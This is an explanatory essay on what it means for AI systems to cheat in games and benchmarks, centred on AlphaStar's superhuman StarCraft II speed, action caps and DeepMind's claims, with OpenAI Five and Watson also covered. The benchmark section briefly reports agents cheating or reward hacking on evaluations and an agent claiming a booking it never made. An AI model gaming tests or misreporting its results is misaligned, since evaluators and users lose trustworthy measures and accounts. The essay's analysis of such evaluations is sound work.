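# Does a machine that wins by perfect execution cheat? The meaning of cheating in AI competitions and benchmarks

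## What does it mean to say that a machine cheated?

People accuse AI systems of cheating in game matches against humans and on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. Often the machine has broken no written rule. In 2018 OpenAI Five, a team of five programs from the company OpenAI, beat five semi-professional players at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams fight over a map. The programs kept to the conditions of the match, but they could read the health and attack strength of every unit in view at once, while a human has to click on the units one by one. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019), a review of such contests, quotes an article on the news site Motherboard that called the programs' advantages "basically cheating". Mein-MMO's article *Google's AI defeats professionals in Starcraft 2, but it has cheated* made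 the same charge against AlphaStar, which beat two professionals at the strategy game StarCraft II.

The obvious reply to a charge of cheating is that a player who keeps to the rules and wins has won. The two sides may agree about what happened in the game but disagree about what "cheating" means. The word has since become common in AI testing. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that every model the institute checked for cheating attempted it.

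### How a match works, and how a benchmark works

A match needs a game, its rules and a channel through which the program can play. In a board game, the channel hardly matters. When AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, a human helper typed in the position and placed the program's stones on the board. Canaan and colleagues remark that a robot arm would not have made it a better Go player.

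Video games are different because humans and programs may not play through the same interface. Korzekwa (2019) explains in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* that a human playing StarCraft II looks at a screen, moves a camera to see other parts of the map, and gives commands with a mouse and keyboard. A program can instead receive a list of units with their positions and condition, and send its commands straight to the game, so it never presses the wrong key. The developer decides much of this before play starts. After the match, the game saves a replay file that lists every player's commands, and anyone can use it to rerun the match. Observers can count the commands (players measure speed in actions per minute, or APM) and argue about them.

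A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a way of scoring them. Systems don't play against an opponent, but their scores are listed together in a table. NIST, the US standards agency, describes the usual combination as tasks that stand in for real-world problems and automatic graders that score the results at scale. In SWE-bench Verified, a typical example, the system receives a report of a bug in real software, and the grader then runs the software's own tests. The system passes if the tests that failed before now succeed and the others still do.

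Most systems that take such tests are agents, which are AI models that work on a task in many steps using tools such as a code runner or a web browser. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines terms for evaluating them. Each attempt at a task is a trial, and evaluators run several because a model's output varies between attempts. The outcome is the state of things at the end of the trial, and the transcript is the full record of what the agent wrote and did during it. An agent may write "Your flight has been booked" in the transcript when the outcome is that the airline's database contains no reservation.

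A grader that only runs tests on finished code shows only whether the code passes. An agent that can execute code and search the web has many ways to make it pass, including some that the designers never thought of, so somebody has to read the transcript to find out how the agent did it.

### Execution, information and decision

"The machine had an advantage" can mean at least three different things, and accusations of cheating tend to run them together.

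An agent's performance depends on what it knows, what it decides and how well it executes that decision. Researchers who estimate the skill of game-playing agents already separate the last two. *Approximate Estimation of High-dimension Execution Skill for Dynamic Agents in Continuous Domains* (2024) divides an agent into a component that picks a target action and a component that carries it out. Decision-making skill is the quality of the reasoning behind the choice, and execution skill is how accurately the agent does what it intended. In symbols, let o be what the agent observes, a the action it picks, and a′ the action that happens. Information is what o contains, decision is the step from o to a, and execution is how closely and how soon a′ matches a.

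Perfect execution means carrying out chosen actions with a speed, accuracy or consistency that no human can match. It need not be flawless, or fast in every respect. OpenAI Five reacted with a delay of 200 milliseconds, which is in theory comparable to a human's. But in a post that Canaan and colleagues cite, the AI researcher Mike Cook noted that the programs interrupted spells and combined their powers in ways that looked impossible for people.

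Perfect execution doesn't require good judgement. Korzekwa mentions simple StarCraft II bots that have existed for years and can control dozens of units individually in a battle, which no human can do, but still can't win a match against a highly skilled player. In Go, by contrast, execution played no part in AlphaGo's victory, because a person placed the stones for it.

Fast calculation is easily confused with fast execution. A chess program that examines a huge number of positions before each move decides quickly, but it carries out its moves no faster or more accurately than anyone else. People have objected to that kind of speed too. Canaan and colleagues quote an analyst of the early 1990s who praised a backgammon program as "smart" because it learned somewhat as humans do, and contrasted it with "dumb" chess programs that merely calculated faster than people. That objection is about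 how a machine decides, so limiting its actions per minute (APM) would not address it.

A rough way to distinguish advantages in information, decision-making and execution is to imagine what the losing human would need from the machine to cancel its advantage. If seeing what the machine saw would be enough, the advantage was information. If the machine's advice would be enough, the advantage was decision-making. If the human would need the machine's ability to carry out the moves, the advantage was execution.

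The test is rough because the three interact. A player who sees the whole StarCraft map at once doesn't have to use commands to move the camera, so better information helps execution. Execution also affects which decisions are good. In darts, the twenty sits between the one and the five, so the treble twenty is a good target for an accurate player, but a less accurate one may score more by aiming elsewhere. The 2024 work on execution skill models this by having the component that picks the target take the agent's own accuracy into account. A machine with perfect execution may therefore be right to choose a plan that would be foolish for a human.

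StarCraft players seem to care about execution, information and decision. *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) defines a fair AI opponent in StarCraft II as one that respects typical mechanical and strategic limits, has no privileged information, and uses tactics that the community accepts. Those conditions correspond fairly closely to the three categories. People who follow AI progress have a narrower interest. Korzekwa points out that we already know computers can do some things faster than people, and that a machine that makes better decisions would be more interesting news.

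### Four senses of "cheated"

Knowing where a machine's advantage came from is not enough to decide whether using it was cheating. Saying that a machine cheated can mean at least four things, and any one of them can be true when the other three are false.

| Sense | What the accuser means | An invented case that fits this sense alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule violation | The machine did what a stated rule of the contest forbids. | Two chess programs both calculate during the opponent's turn, openly and equally, though the rules forbid it. |
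| Unfair advantage | The machine won through an asymmetry that does not belong in the contest, whether or not a rule forbids it. | At a party game for people of ordinary reach, a robot with a two-metre arm grabs every prize, in plain view and against no rule; nobody is testing its abilities. |
| Deception | Somebody misled the opponent, the judge or the public about how the result came about. | A program wins a Go match cleanly, and its maker tells reporters that it trained for a week when it trained for a year. |
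| Invalid measurement | The score does not show the ability that the test's designers meant to measure. | A program takes a reading test alone and gets full marks by always picking the longest answer, which its maker explains in the published results. |

Some of these cases sound odd as examples of cheating because in ordinary life the different senses of the word apply together. A student who copies from a neighbour breaks a rule, gains an edge over the class, misleads the teacher and gets a grade that is a poor measure of what the student knows, so nobody has to ask which of these made it cheating. With machines, some of these features are often present without the others.

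Official definitions for AI tests also differ on this. AISI's definition covers actions that are out of scope or against the rules, and does not imply deceptive intent. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written by Hamin and Edelman for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, defines cheating by the damage it does to the measurement.

Unfair advantage is the hardest of the four to define because it depends on what one thinks the contest is for. According to Canaan and colleagues, people commonly consider a competition unfair if circumstances that should not affect the game substantially favour one side. They imagine a version of chess in which players who can lift more weight start with better pieces. That would be unfair, but few people would call weightlifting unfair because it favours the strong. They also note that people praise a human player for knowing more, calculating further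 ahead or handling stress better than the opponent, but may call the same advantages unfair in a machine. This could be simple inconsistency, or it could be that contests between humans depend on an assumed range of ability that nobody wrote down because no player had ever fallen outside it.

Accusations of deception are usually aimed at people, and a team can face one even if its machine played impeccably. Some of the argument over AlphaStar was about whether its developer, DeepMind, had presented the matches honestly. Candour answers that complaint but not necessarily the others. Chua and colleagues had 32 people play StarCraft II against a strong AI, after telling some of them about its superhuman abilities, and ran related trials with simulated players. Disclosure could reduce suspicion, but it also frustrated novices, and experienced players took it as confirmation that they could not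 win and turned to lesser goals, such as making the game last longer. I wouldn't put much weight on the details, because the human sample is small and much of the data comes from the simulated players. But it is at least plausible that a player can know exactly what the opponent is and still feel cheated.

A measurement can be invalid without anyone having done wrong. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench. A researcher then found several faults in the test, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After repairs, and with a less restrictive setup around the model, the score rose to 95%. The 42% was also a bad measurement, but it was too low, and people call a wrong score cheating only when it is too high.

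### Agreeing on the facts and disagreeing about the word

Suppose an agent is tested on fixing a bug, and the instructions allow it to use the web. It searches for the bug, finds a fix that the software's maintainers published last year, and copies it. The fix passes the tests, and the agent says in its closing message that it copied the fix.

Two engineers read the transcript. One thinks the agent did not cheat, because it had permission to search and hid nothing. The other thinks it did, because its score will go into a table of bug-fixing ability and it did not work out how to fix a bug. They agree about what the agent searched for and copied, but the first uses "cheat" to mean rule violation or deception, while the second uses it to mean invalid measurement. Each is right in their own sense of the word, and once they notice this, they only have to decide whether the score should count.

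Other disagreements do depend on a fact. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that gives agents opportunities to cheat, points out that looking up an existing proof can be entirely appropriate when a user simply wants a proof, but can be cheating when the task is an interview that tests the agent's own work. The agent has the same files in both cases but different instructions. If the two engineers had read different instructions, they could have settled their argument by comparing them.

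### Who is the contestant?

A model needs a harness to take an agent benchmark. The harness is the software that gives the model instructions, tools and memory during the test. (Anthropic calls this the agent harness to distinguish it from the evaluation harness, which runs the tasks and adds up the grades.) An agent's score therefore measures the model and the harness together, and the harness can affect it a great deal.

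ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that puts agents into unfamiliar environments whose mechanics they have to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The model scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The first run cost $26,000 and the second cost $19,000.

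OpenAI and ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, had already argued about this over an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI changed two settings, and its *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* defended the change because it matched how the company trains and deploys its models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without any provider's special settings keeps the comparison fair. A harness built for one company's models looks like outside help if the contestant is the bare model, but if the contestant is the product that customers use, the standard harness distorts the result.

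In a match, too, accusing the machine of cheating is different from accusing the people who prepared it. When IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, its team had prepared most thoroughly for the openings they expected him to play. According to the team, none of that specific preparation came up in the games, but Kasparov was still playing against both the machine and its team.

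The *Leaderboard integrity update* for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical computer tasks, uses "cheating" for cases where the people who submit a result alter the benchmark to their agent's advantage or give the agent information about particular tasks. When the model itself exploits a loophole, the update calls it "reward hacking". The distinction matters in practice because if a company's engineers put answers into the harness, the model may only be following its instructions, and a reader who looks only at the model's conduct could find nothing wrong.

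## Did AlphaStar beat professional StarCraft players by playing faster than a human can?

AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, probably did win at least in part by playing faster than a human can. In December 2018 it won ten games in a row against two professionals, and in the decisive fights it gave precise commands faster than any human has clearly been shown to. It is much harder to say whether it would have lost at human speed. Some people objected to how the program played, and others objected to how DeepMind described its play.

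### Ten wins and a loss

A StarCraft II player starts with a base and a few workers, gathers resources, builds an army, and wins by destroying all the opponent's buildings. Players call managing the economy "macro" and controlling individual units in a fight "micro". The three playable races, Terran, Protoss and Zerg, differ so much that most professionals specialise in one.

AlphaStar's first professional opponent was Dario Wünsch, who plays as TLO. He specializes in Zerg but had to play Protoss, because the program could only play Protoss against Protoss. AlphaStar won 5–0 on 12 December. On 19 December, after more training, it won 5–0 against Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa), a higher-ranked player who specializes in Protoss. DeepMind kept both results secret. According to Irpan (2019), MaNa later recalled that project managers made the two players cover their team shirts with DeepMind hoodies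 so that nobody in the office would guess what was going on.

DeepMind announced the wins in a live broadcast on 24 January 2019. In one more game during the broadcast, MaNa beat a new version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera around the map as humans do. *Have Hope, Humanity* (Newcomb, 2019) put the humans' record at one win in 11 games.

DeepMind trained hundreds of versions of AlphaStar against one another and used a different one, with its own preferred units, for each game against the professionals. The AI researcher Vanessa Volz told Rock Paper Shotgun, in *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1*, that some of AlphaStar's strategies were unfamiliar to the professionals, so it may have been "out-surprising" them rather than out-thinking them. Surprise is therefore a third possible explanation for the wins, besides speed and better judgement.

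### What AlphaStar saw and how it fought

AlphaStar received a list of units instead of a picture. DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, compares the program's view in the ten December games to playing with the map zoomed out. The program could observe every visible unit at once without moving a camera, but it couldn't see through the "fog of war", which hides whatever a player's own units can't see.

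The form of the data also helped AlphaStar detect cloaked units, which a human opponent sees only as a faint shimmer. Irpan points out that AlphaStar didn't have to spot the shimmer, because its data listed the cloaked unit and its position. As soon as MaNa's Dark Templars, which are cloaked attackers, came into range, AlphaStar started building units to counter them.

AlphaStar had handicaps. It took an average of 350 milliseconds to act on an observation, and DeepMind capped the number of actions it could take.

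AlphaStar relied heavily on Stalkers, ranged units that can "blink", or jump a short distance. Immortals normally counter Stalkers, but when MaNa used them in the fourth game, AlphaStar wore them down until none were left. Irpan describes it controlling three groups of Stalkers at once, each making hit-and-run attacks. One reader who replied to Korzekwa concluded that StarCraft II isn't balanced for superhuman micro, since a big army of Stalkers shouldn't beat a big army of Immortals. After the broadcast, MaNa attributed AlphaStar's wins to mechanics, the players' word for execution, and said he thought the games had involved few crucial decisions.

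### Why average APM misleads

DeepMind used averages to argue that AlphaStar was no faster than a human. A graph in its announcement showed mean actions per minute (APM) of 277 for AlphaStar, 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. Korzekwa, who analysed the replays with different software, got lower numbers for the second game against MaNa, 180 for AlphaStar and 270 for MaNa. The two counts aren't directly comparable, but in both, AlphaStar's rate was roughly 70% of MaNa's.

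In that second game, AlphaStar's busiest five seconds came to 495 APM and MaNa's to 615, but Korzekwa found that the two players used their commands differently. MaNa's peaks came early in the game, when there was little to do, and consisted mostly of switching back and forth between control groups, which are sets of units or buildings that a player assigns to a key. The switching gave no new orders, and Korzekwa guesses that MaNa was warming up his fingers or keeping himself occupied. AlphaStar's peak came in the fight that probably won it the game. It was moving units into position, concentrating fire on the weakest enemies, and lifting others off the ground to disable them, while still giving a few orders back at its base.

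Players call the extra commands spam clicks. Korzekwa added them on purpose in a casual game against StarCraft's built-in opponent. His average rose from 50 APM to 130, and he played about as well as he had in an earlier game without them.

Useful commands can inflate the count too. The top player Serral once reached 600 APM for ten seconds, or 100 actions, but about a third of those came from holding down a key to turn a large batch of larvae into soldiers. A computer with the right settings can repeat a held key more than 100 times a second, which produces over 6,000 APM from holding down one key. On 29 January, five days after the announcement, DeepMind added a clarification to its graph explaining that rapid-fire keys and a way of assigning control groups had raised TLO's remarkable average. It also acknowledged that AlphaStar's bursts of effective APM were sometimes higher than those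 of both players.

"Effective" APM is meant to count only the commands that matter by filtering out redundant ones. It helps, but identifying the redundant commands involves guesswork. For example, Liquipedia's *Actions per Minute* explains that a player on a slow connection has good reason to repeat an order in case the first one gets lost.

Actions per minute (APM) also doesn't measure accuracy. A human who wants to pull one damaged Stalker out of a crowd has to find it and click on it, and under pressure will sometimes miss. AlphaStar selected the unit directly, without aiming a mouse. If both give 300 commands in a minute, the program will probably accomplish more with them.

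### How fast were the fights?

Because the average wasn't useful, Korzekwa compared five-second peaks in combat. He asked users of a StarCraft forum to name exceptionally fast professionals and found 51 replays of tournament games with them. Some were too old to open. He dropped others because they repeated players, maps or match-ups, or because he already had enough data, and kept 15. For each player he recorded the three highest peaks of the game, watched the replay to judge whether they happened in combat, and added two to four more stretches of fighting. He did the same for AlphaStar's five games against MaNa.

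The professionals often reached 550 to 600 APM outside combat. In combat their peaks were mostly between 200 and 350, with a few much higher. The higher peaks included spam clicks or orders to buildings at home, and Korzekwa couldn't say with confidence that any human had passed 400 to 450 APM on combat commands alone. One professional won a game with a combat peak of 215.

AlphaStar averaged more than 400 actions per minute (APM) over five seconds of combat 14 times, and six times it stayed above 500 APM for more than five seconds. Its lowest peak in any game it won against MaNa was just under 500 APM. Korzekwa saw no spam clicks or control-group switching in these bursts. He concluded that AlphaStar's speed advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the match.

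He also lists several weaknesses in the method. The forum's users may have missed faster players. Korzekwa is not an expert on the game, and he decided by eye what counted as combat. The software's timing of some events was off by a few seconds, which is a serious problem when the measurement covers only five seconds. The choice of five seconds was also somewhat arbitrary.

These problems matter more when AlphaStar is compared with the fastest humans than with typical professionals. A typical professional peak of 200 to 350 APM is 17 to 29 commands in five seconds, while AlphaStar's lowest peak in a game it won was about 41, so only a large error could close that gap. But the highest human peak that Korzekwa thought possible, 450 APM, is between 37 and 38 commands, which is close to AlphaStar's figure. A sceptic could reasonably say that a slightly better sample of humans might match AlphaStar's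 number of commands, but would still have to find a human who issues commands that fast with almost none wasted.

The software also ignored camera movements. MaNa had to move the camera during a fight and AlphaStar didn't, so some of the apparent difference in speed came from a difference in what the two sides could see.

### The arithmetic of a cap

DeepMind had capped AlphaStar's rate of actions, yet viewers of the broadcast saw its actions per minute (APM) jump to 900 and even 1,500. The way such caps work partly explains these jumps.

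A limit on the number of actions in a time window caps a program's average speed over that window, but the program can act faster than that for part of it. If a program may take 50 actions in any five seconds, its average over a full five seconds can't exceed 600 actions per minute (APM). But if it takes all 50 within one second, its rate for that second is 3,000 APM.

DeepMind used this same cap over five seconds. Irpan, citing the team's question-and-answer session on Reddit, gives the limits as 600 APM over five seconds, 400 over 15 seconds and 300 over 60 seconds, which allow 50, 100 and 300 actions respectively. The longer windows stop the program from fighting at 600 APM for a whole minute, but they don't limit how many of the 50 actions it can take in a single second.

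AlphaStar probably never got near 3,000 actions a minute. The game advances in steps of about 45 milliseconds, so a program that takes at most one action per step can take no more than about 1,330 a minute.

The speed figures also depend on what counts as an action. DeepMind's second post, *AlphaStar* (October 2019), explains that one action by the program can combine a selection, an ability and a target, which the game's own counter records as up to three actions. If the January caps used the same unit, 600 actions by DeepMind's count could appear on screen as up to 1,800. In that case, the bursts that shocked viewers were within DeepMind's own limits, and AlphaStar broke no rule.

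According to Irpan, DeepMind meant AlphaStar's APM limits to reflect both the average and the burst APM of professionals. But humans reach their highest bursts by holding down keys or flicking between control groups, and rarely in a fight. A cap based on those bursts lets a program use all of those actions in combat. AlphaStar seems to have done something like this. Korzekwa observed that it saved many of its limited actions until it could use them to destroy enemy forces.

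Irpan suggested an easy fix, which was to tighten the caps and add one over a shorter window, such as a second.

### Did DeepMind mislead the public?

Aleksi Pietikäinen made the best-known case against DeepMind in an essay published soon after the broadcast. He put AlphaStar's speed at more than 1,000 APM over stretches of five seconds and more than 1,500 for fractions of a second, and argued that the fastest humans can't keep up 500 for more than a second or two. His figures are well above Korzekwa's, probably in part because people were using different counters, but both men thought the program had fought at superhuman speed. Pietikäinen also argued that DeepMind had claimed to hold the program to what is physically possible for a human, had failed, and most likely knew it. Slashdot's *Can DeepMind's AI Really Beat Human Starcraft II Champions?* quotes his complaint that AlphaStar was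 winning "specifically because it is demonstrating superhuman execution", and Slashdot asked in its own summary whether the program had been cheating.

Pietikäinen thought AlphaStar had learned to spam click because it began its training by imitating human replays. The useless clicks would have used up its allowance under a strict cap, so he suspected that DeepMind loosened the cap. That would have left room for superhuman bursts whenever the program's clicks were useful.

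Young, in *AI Hasn’t Really Mastered StarCraft II*, objected to claims that made it sound as if AlphaStar played with human-like limits on speed and perception, but not to the program itself or even to conditions that favoured it. The Escapist objected to DeepMind's statement that the matches took place "without any game restrictions", since the human could play only one race on one map.

The weakest part of the announcement was its conclusion. DeepMind wrote that the results suggested AlphaStar had won through better decisions, "rather than superior click-rate, faster reaction times, or the raw interface". The results came from two new programs that DeepMind trained in the same way, except that one saw the whole map and the other had to use a camera. The camera version was almost as strong on the company's internal leaderboard. That is decent evidence about the value of seeing the whole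 map, at least in games between programs, but not about click rate, because both versions and all their opponents on the leaderboard had a program's speed and accuracy.

In DeepMind's defence, the company itself published much of the evidence its critics used. It mentioned in its announcement that AlphaStar's actions might be more precise than a human's, and it described the zoomed-out view. It also released the replays of all the games, which Korzekwa needed for his analysis, and it had consulted professionals about the caps.

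Irpan defends the company on slightly different grounds. He argues that everything it said about APM was true, but that viewers who heard AlphaStar's average was below a professional's expected the program to play like a very good human. When it did something no human could, he says, it broke an "implicit contract". He thinks nobody would have been upset if AlphaStar had used thousands of APM throughout, since DeepMind would never have claimed that its speed was human. That may be too optimistic, given that some players in Chua and colleagues' experiment were frustrated even though they knew about their opponent's abilities. But Irpan's argument explains why people were as angry about the company as about the program.

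The comparison of averages was misleading, whether or not anyone intended it to be. People who knew StarCraft could see that the averages had little to do with how AlphaStar won, but others would have concluded that speed played no part. Pietikäinen's claim that DeepMind knew this is plausible, because the team included serious StarCraft players, but it is a guess about what they were thinking.

Irpan also argues that speed alone doesn't explain AlphaStar's wins. Bots that were even faster had never come near professional level, so AlphaStar must have been making good decisions about when to attack and when to retreat. This argument is strong, but it doesn't show that AlphaStar's decisions were better than MaNa's.

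### What the camera game shows

In the January game, DeepMind took away AlphaStar's view of the whole map, and AlphaStar lost. This at first looks like a test of how much that view had helped. A reader of *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019) proposed that the headline should have given two results, 10–0 for the version with the full view and 0–1 for the version with the camera.

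The new version used the camera, but it had also trained for only seven days, half as long as the versions that beat MaNa in December. That was about as much training as the versions that beat TLO had, and those lost 94% of their games against the ones that later beat MaNa. The new version might well have lost to MaNa even with the full view.

MaNa had changed too, having played five games against AlphaStar. He scouted carefully, built a strong army of Immortals, and found a way to harass the program that it couldn't handle sensibly. Korzekwa thinks the December versions may have had the same weakness, which MaNa just hadn't found yet. But he leans towards the camera and the short training as the main causes, partly because the new version seemed less willing to split its forces and worse at handling events on opposite sides of the map, as one would expect of a player who can't look at both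 places at once.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues at DeepMind later made a cleaner comparison in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature*. They took programs that had only learned to imitate humans and tested them against StarCraft's built-in "Elite" opponent. The programs won 87% of games with the camera and 96% without it. So the full view does help, though a test against such a weak opponent doesn't show whether it would have decided a game against MaNa.

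The January game is even less relevant to the dispute over speed. DeepMind announced a change to what the program could see, so a loss after that change can't show that fast clicking won the earlier games.

### The anonymous games of 2019

DeepMind's next test addressed both complaints. In July 2019 European players could opt in to games against AlphaStar on Battle.net, StarCraft's official online service, without knowing which of their opponents it was. Blizzard, the game's publisher, told them that the program would use a camera-like view and that its caps, including the one on peak APM, would be tighter than in the demonstration matches.

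The new cap was 22 actions in any five seconds, or 264 actions per minute (APM), less than half the old limit. It was looser than it sounds, because the game's counter can count 22 actions as many as 66, or 792 APM. All 22 could also fit into about one second if the program acted at every game step, although it usually waited much longer between observations, 370 milliseconds on average.

The cap also covers only "non-duplicate" actions, so repeats of the same command don't count toward it. If spam clicks had been using up AlphaStar's allowance, as Pietikäinen theorized, leaving them out of the count would solve the problem without permitting faster fighting. Vinyals and colleagues found that the new limit did not weaken the version that had learned only from humans. Whatever the reason for the looser caps in January, a program trained on human replays didn't need them to play well.

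| Version | View | Cap on actions | Training after imitation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2018 | Everything its units could see, at once | 50 in 5 seconds, 100 in 15, 300 in 60 | About 7 days (TLO), 14 days (MaNa) | 10 wins in 10 games |
| January 2019 | About one screen at a time | No separate figure | 7 days | Lost to MaNa |
| Final online version, 2019 | Camera view | 22 non-duplicate actions in 5 seconds | 44 days | 61 wins in 90 games |

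Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that AlphaStar's 61 wins came against high-ranking opponents. AlphaStar now played all three races, with ratings of 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg. Those ratings put it in the Grandmaster league, which is limited to 200 players per region, and above 99.8% of ranked players in Europe.

After 50 games, some players suspected that AlphaStar was behind three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. Their replays showed actions that looked extremely difficult or impossible for a human, even with the new limits. Korzekwa noticed that the accounts never used control groups, and he knew of no high-level player who does without them. AlphaStar didn't need them because it could still select any set of units directly. DeepMind began switching accounts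 to hide the program again.

The paper compares AlphaStar's actions per minute (APM) with those of humans on the same service. As Protoss, AlphaStar averaged 205 APM and peaked at 621, while the humans averaged 234 and peaked at 1,814. The human peak for Zerg was 4,199, which is hard to explain unless players were holding keys down. The comparison of peaks therefore has the same flaw as DeepMind's graph in January, a flaw that Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft* pointed out at the time. The replays that Korzekwa looked at are more reassuring, because AlphaStar reached at most about 380 APM in those games, and not in combat.

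TLO, who had advised on the limits, judged that the program's control was excellent but no longer felt superhuman, and that playing against it felt "very fair". He was well placed to compare the two versions because he had lost to the first. But by then he was also a member of the team and an author of the paper, so his approval isn't independent. MaNa also praised the program and said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

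The ratings give a rough idea of how much the changes weakened AlphaStar. To check their method, Vinyals and colleagues calculated TLO's rating from his 200 most recent games and got 6,334. They estimate the chance that a player rated r beats one rated r′ as Φ((r − r′)/568), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Based on its Protoss rating, AlphaStar would have about a 46% chance of beating TLO. In December the program had beaten him in all five games. The comparison is loose because TLO wasn't playing his own race in December and the new version had to handle more maps and all three races. Still, it fits the view that the first AlphaStar owed a good part of its dominance to advantages the later one lacked.

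But letting the program act faster didn't always make it better. When Vinyals and colleagues trained versions with different caps and tested them against other AlphaStar programs, a tighter cap made them considerably weaker, but so did a looser one. They suggest that a program allowed more actions may refine its micro instead of learning a variety of strategies. TLO likewise told Rock Paper Shotgun that before DeepMind restricted the program's APM, its style of play was "a little bit degenerate", with one favoured unit and one perfectly executed attack that ended the game. Afterwards, he said, it explored more of the game.

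By late 2019 there was good evidence that a program could outplay almost all humans at something close to human speed, but not that it could outplay the very best players. Dave Churchill, an AI researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, told Scientific American that AlphaStar was the strongest StarCraft program so far but was still vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen and not close to world champion level.

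### Have later programs settled it?

AlphaStar did not really beat professionals by playing faster than a human can. *SCC*, a 2021 paper on a program called StarCraft Commander, reports that the program beat top professionals in a live event and needed an order of magnitude less computation than AlphaStar. This result goes further than AlphaStar's did after its limits became stricter. But a win over professionals can show that a program made better decisions only if people agree on how fast and how precisely it was allowed to act. Vinyals and colleagues, who spent months working out such limits with professionals and Blizzard, concede that there is no universally accepted notion of fairness for real-time matches between humans and computers.

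## Is it unfair if the machine gets its information in another form?

Getting information in a different form usually isn't unfair in itself. AlphaGo gained no advantage over Lee Sedol by having a human helper relay the moves, because Go doesn't test eyesight. The difference can be unfair in games where people compete partly at finding or noticing things and the machine doesn't have to.

People who complain about a machine's information may mean any of three things. The most serious is that the machine sees facts that the rules hide from its opponent. A StarCraft program that saw through the fog of war would break a rule and have an unfair advantage, unless its opponent had agreed to it. StarCraft II offers an opponent like this for practice, and the game's menu labels it a cheater. AlphaStar could view the whole map at once, but the fog of war still hid whatever its own units could not see.

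A machine may get the same facts as its opponent in an easier form, such as a list instead of a picture. Whether this is unfair depends on the game, but it rarely breaks a rule, because the people who wrote the rules assumed every player would be looking at a screen.

A machine may also use stored knowledge that a human may not consult. Chess players can't open a book during a game, but a chess program can have the book stored in its files. Whether this breaks the rule against consulting books depends on whether one thinks of those files as the program's notes or as its memory, and nobody needed to decide that when all the players were human.

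### Seven dimensions of fairness

Input and stored knowledge are two of the seven dimensions on which Canaan and colleagues compare a human and a machine.

| Dimension | What it compares | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | How each side perceives the game | A program receives a list of objects and their positions, while a human has to scroll the view or click on units. |
| Output | How each side acts on the game | A human has to press physical buttons, with limited speed and precision. |
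| Experience | How long each side has played, and under what conditions | AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned entirely from games against itself. |
| Knowledge | What each side can use that others have compiled | Deep Blue had tables of opening moves and endgames. |
| Compute | How much computing power each side has | A program that searches ahead examines far more positions than a person can. |
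| Psychological | How far emotion and fatigue affect each side | Kasparov spoke of fear and of the need to rest, neither of which troubled Deep Blue. |
| Common sense | What each side knows about the world outside the game | A human guesses that coins are worth collecting and that cracked walls will break. |

Some of these gaps are enormous. When OpenAI (2018) introduced OpenAI Five, the program was playing 180 years' worth of Dota against itself every day. Other gaps are hard to measure. Canaan and colleagues consider comparing computing power in watts, but nobody knows how much of a human player's energy goes into the game rather than into staying alive.

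They conclude that a completely fair match would need a machine essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human, with a human's history of experiences. They argue against the idea that a win over humans could show human-level intelligence, but they don't infer that such wins are worthless.

Complete fairness is too strict a standard for judging a match. Two human chess players also differ in experience, knowledge and nerves, and hardly anyone wants a rule to even those out. Canaan and colleagues note that organisers of human competitions usually treat differences in input and output as matters of fairness, for instance by creating weight divisions, and treat other differences as skill. Their definition of unfairness also depends on what should affect the game, so one has to decide for each dimension whether the game is supposed to reward it. The answer will differ between chess, a quiz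 show and Dota.

### Watson and the buzzer

In *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz show, the host reads out a clue and the first contestant to press a buzzer gets to answer. A right answer earns the clue's dollar value and a wrong one costs the same amount. Contestants can read the clue while the host is speaking, but they can't buzz in until the host finishes and a member of the show's staff switches on a light. Pressing too early locks a contestant out for about a quarter of a second.

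In a Jeopardy! match broadcast in February 2011, IBM's computer Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the show's two most successful players. Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600.

Watson could not see or hear. IBM's Gondek (2010) explains in *How Watson “sees,” “hears,” and “speaks” to play Jeopardy!* that Watson received each clue as a text message at the moment the clue appeared on the board, and an electronic signal at the moment the light came on. Gondek told IT Jungle that parsing the clues, finding responses and working out a betting strategy were hard enough without adding speech recognition.

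Getting the clue as text probably didn't help Watson much, since Jennings and Rutter could read the clue too, and everybody had to wait for the host to finish reading it before buzzing in. Watson's inability to hear was also a disadvantage, because a rival's wrong answer often gives the next contestant a hint. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a clue about a university in New Jersey. A contestant who hears a rival wrongly answer "Princeton" can be almost certain that "Rutgers" is right. The show did leave out audio and video clues for Watson, but according to Gondek it does the same for contestants with impaired sight or hearing.

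The signal for the light mattered much more. At first Watson had no physical buzzer. *IBM computer taking on 'Jeopardy!' champs for $1M* (Fitzgerald, 2011) quotes an IBM spokeswoman who said the show wanted Watson to hit a real one, as a human has to, to make the game as fair as possible. IBM fitted a mechanical thumb to the same type of buzzer the other contestants used.

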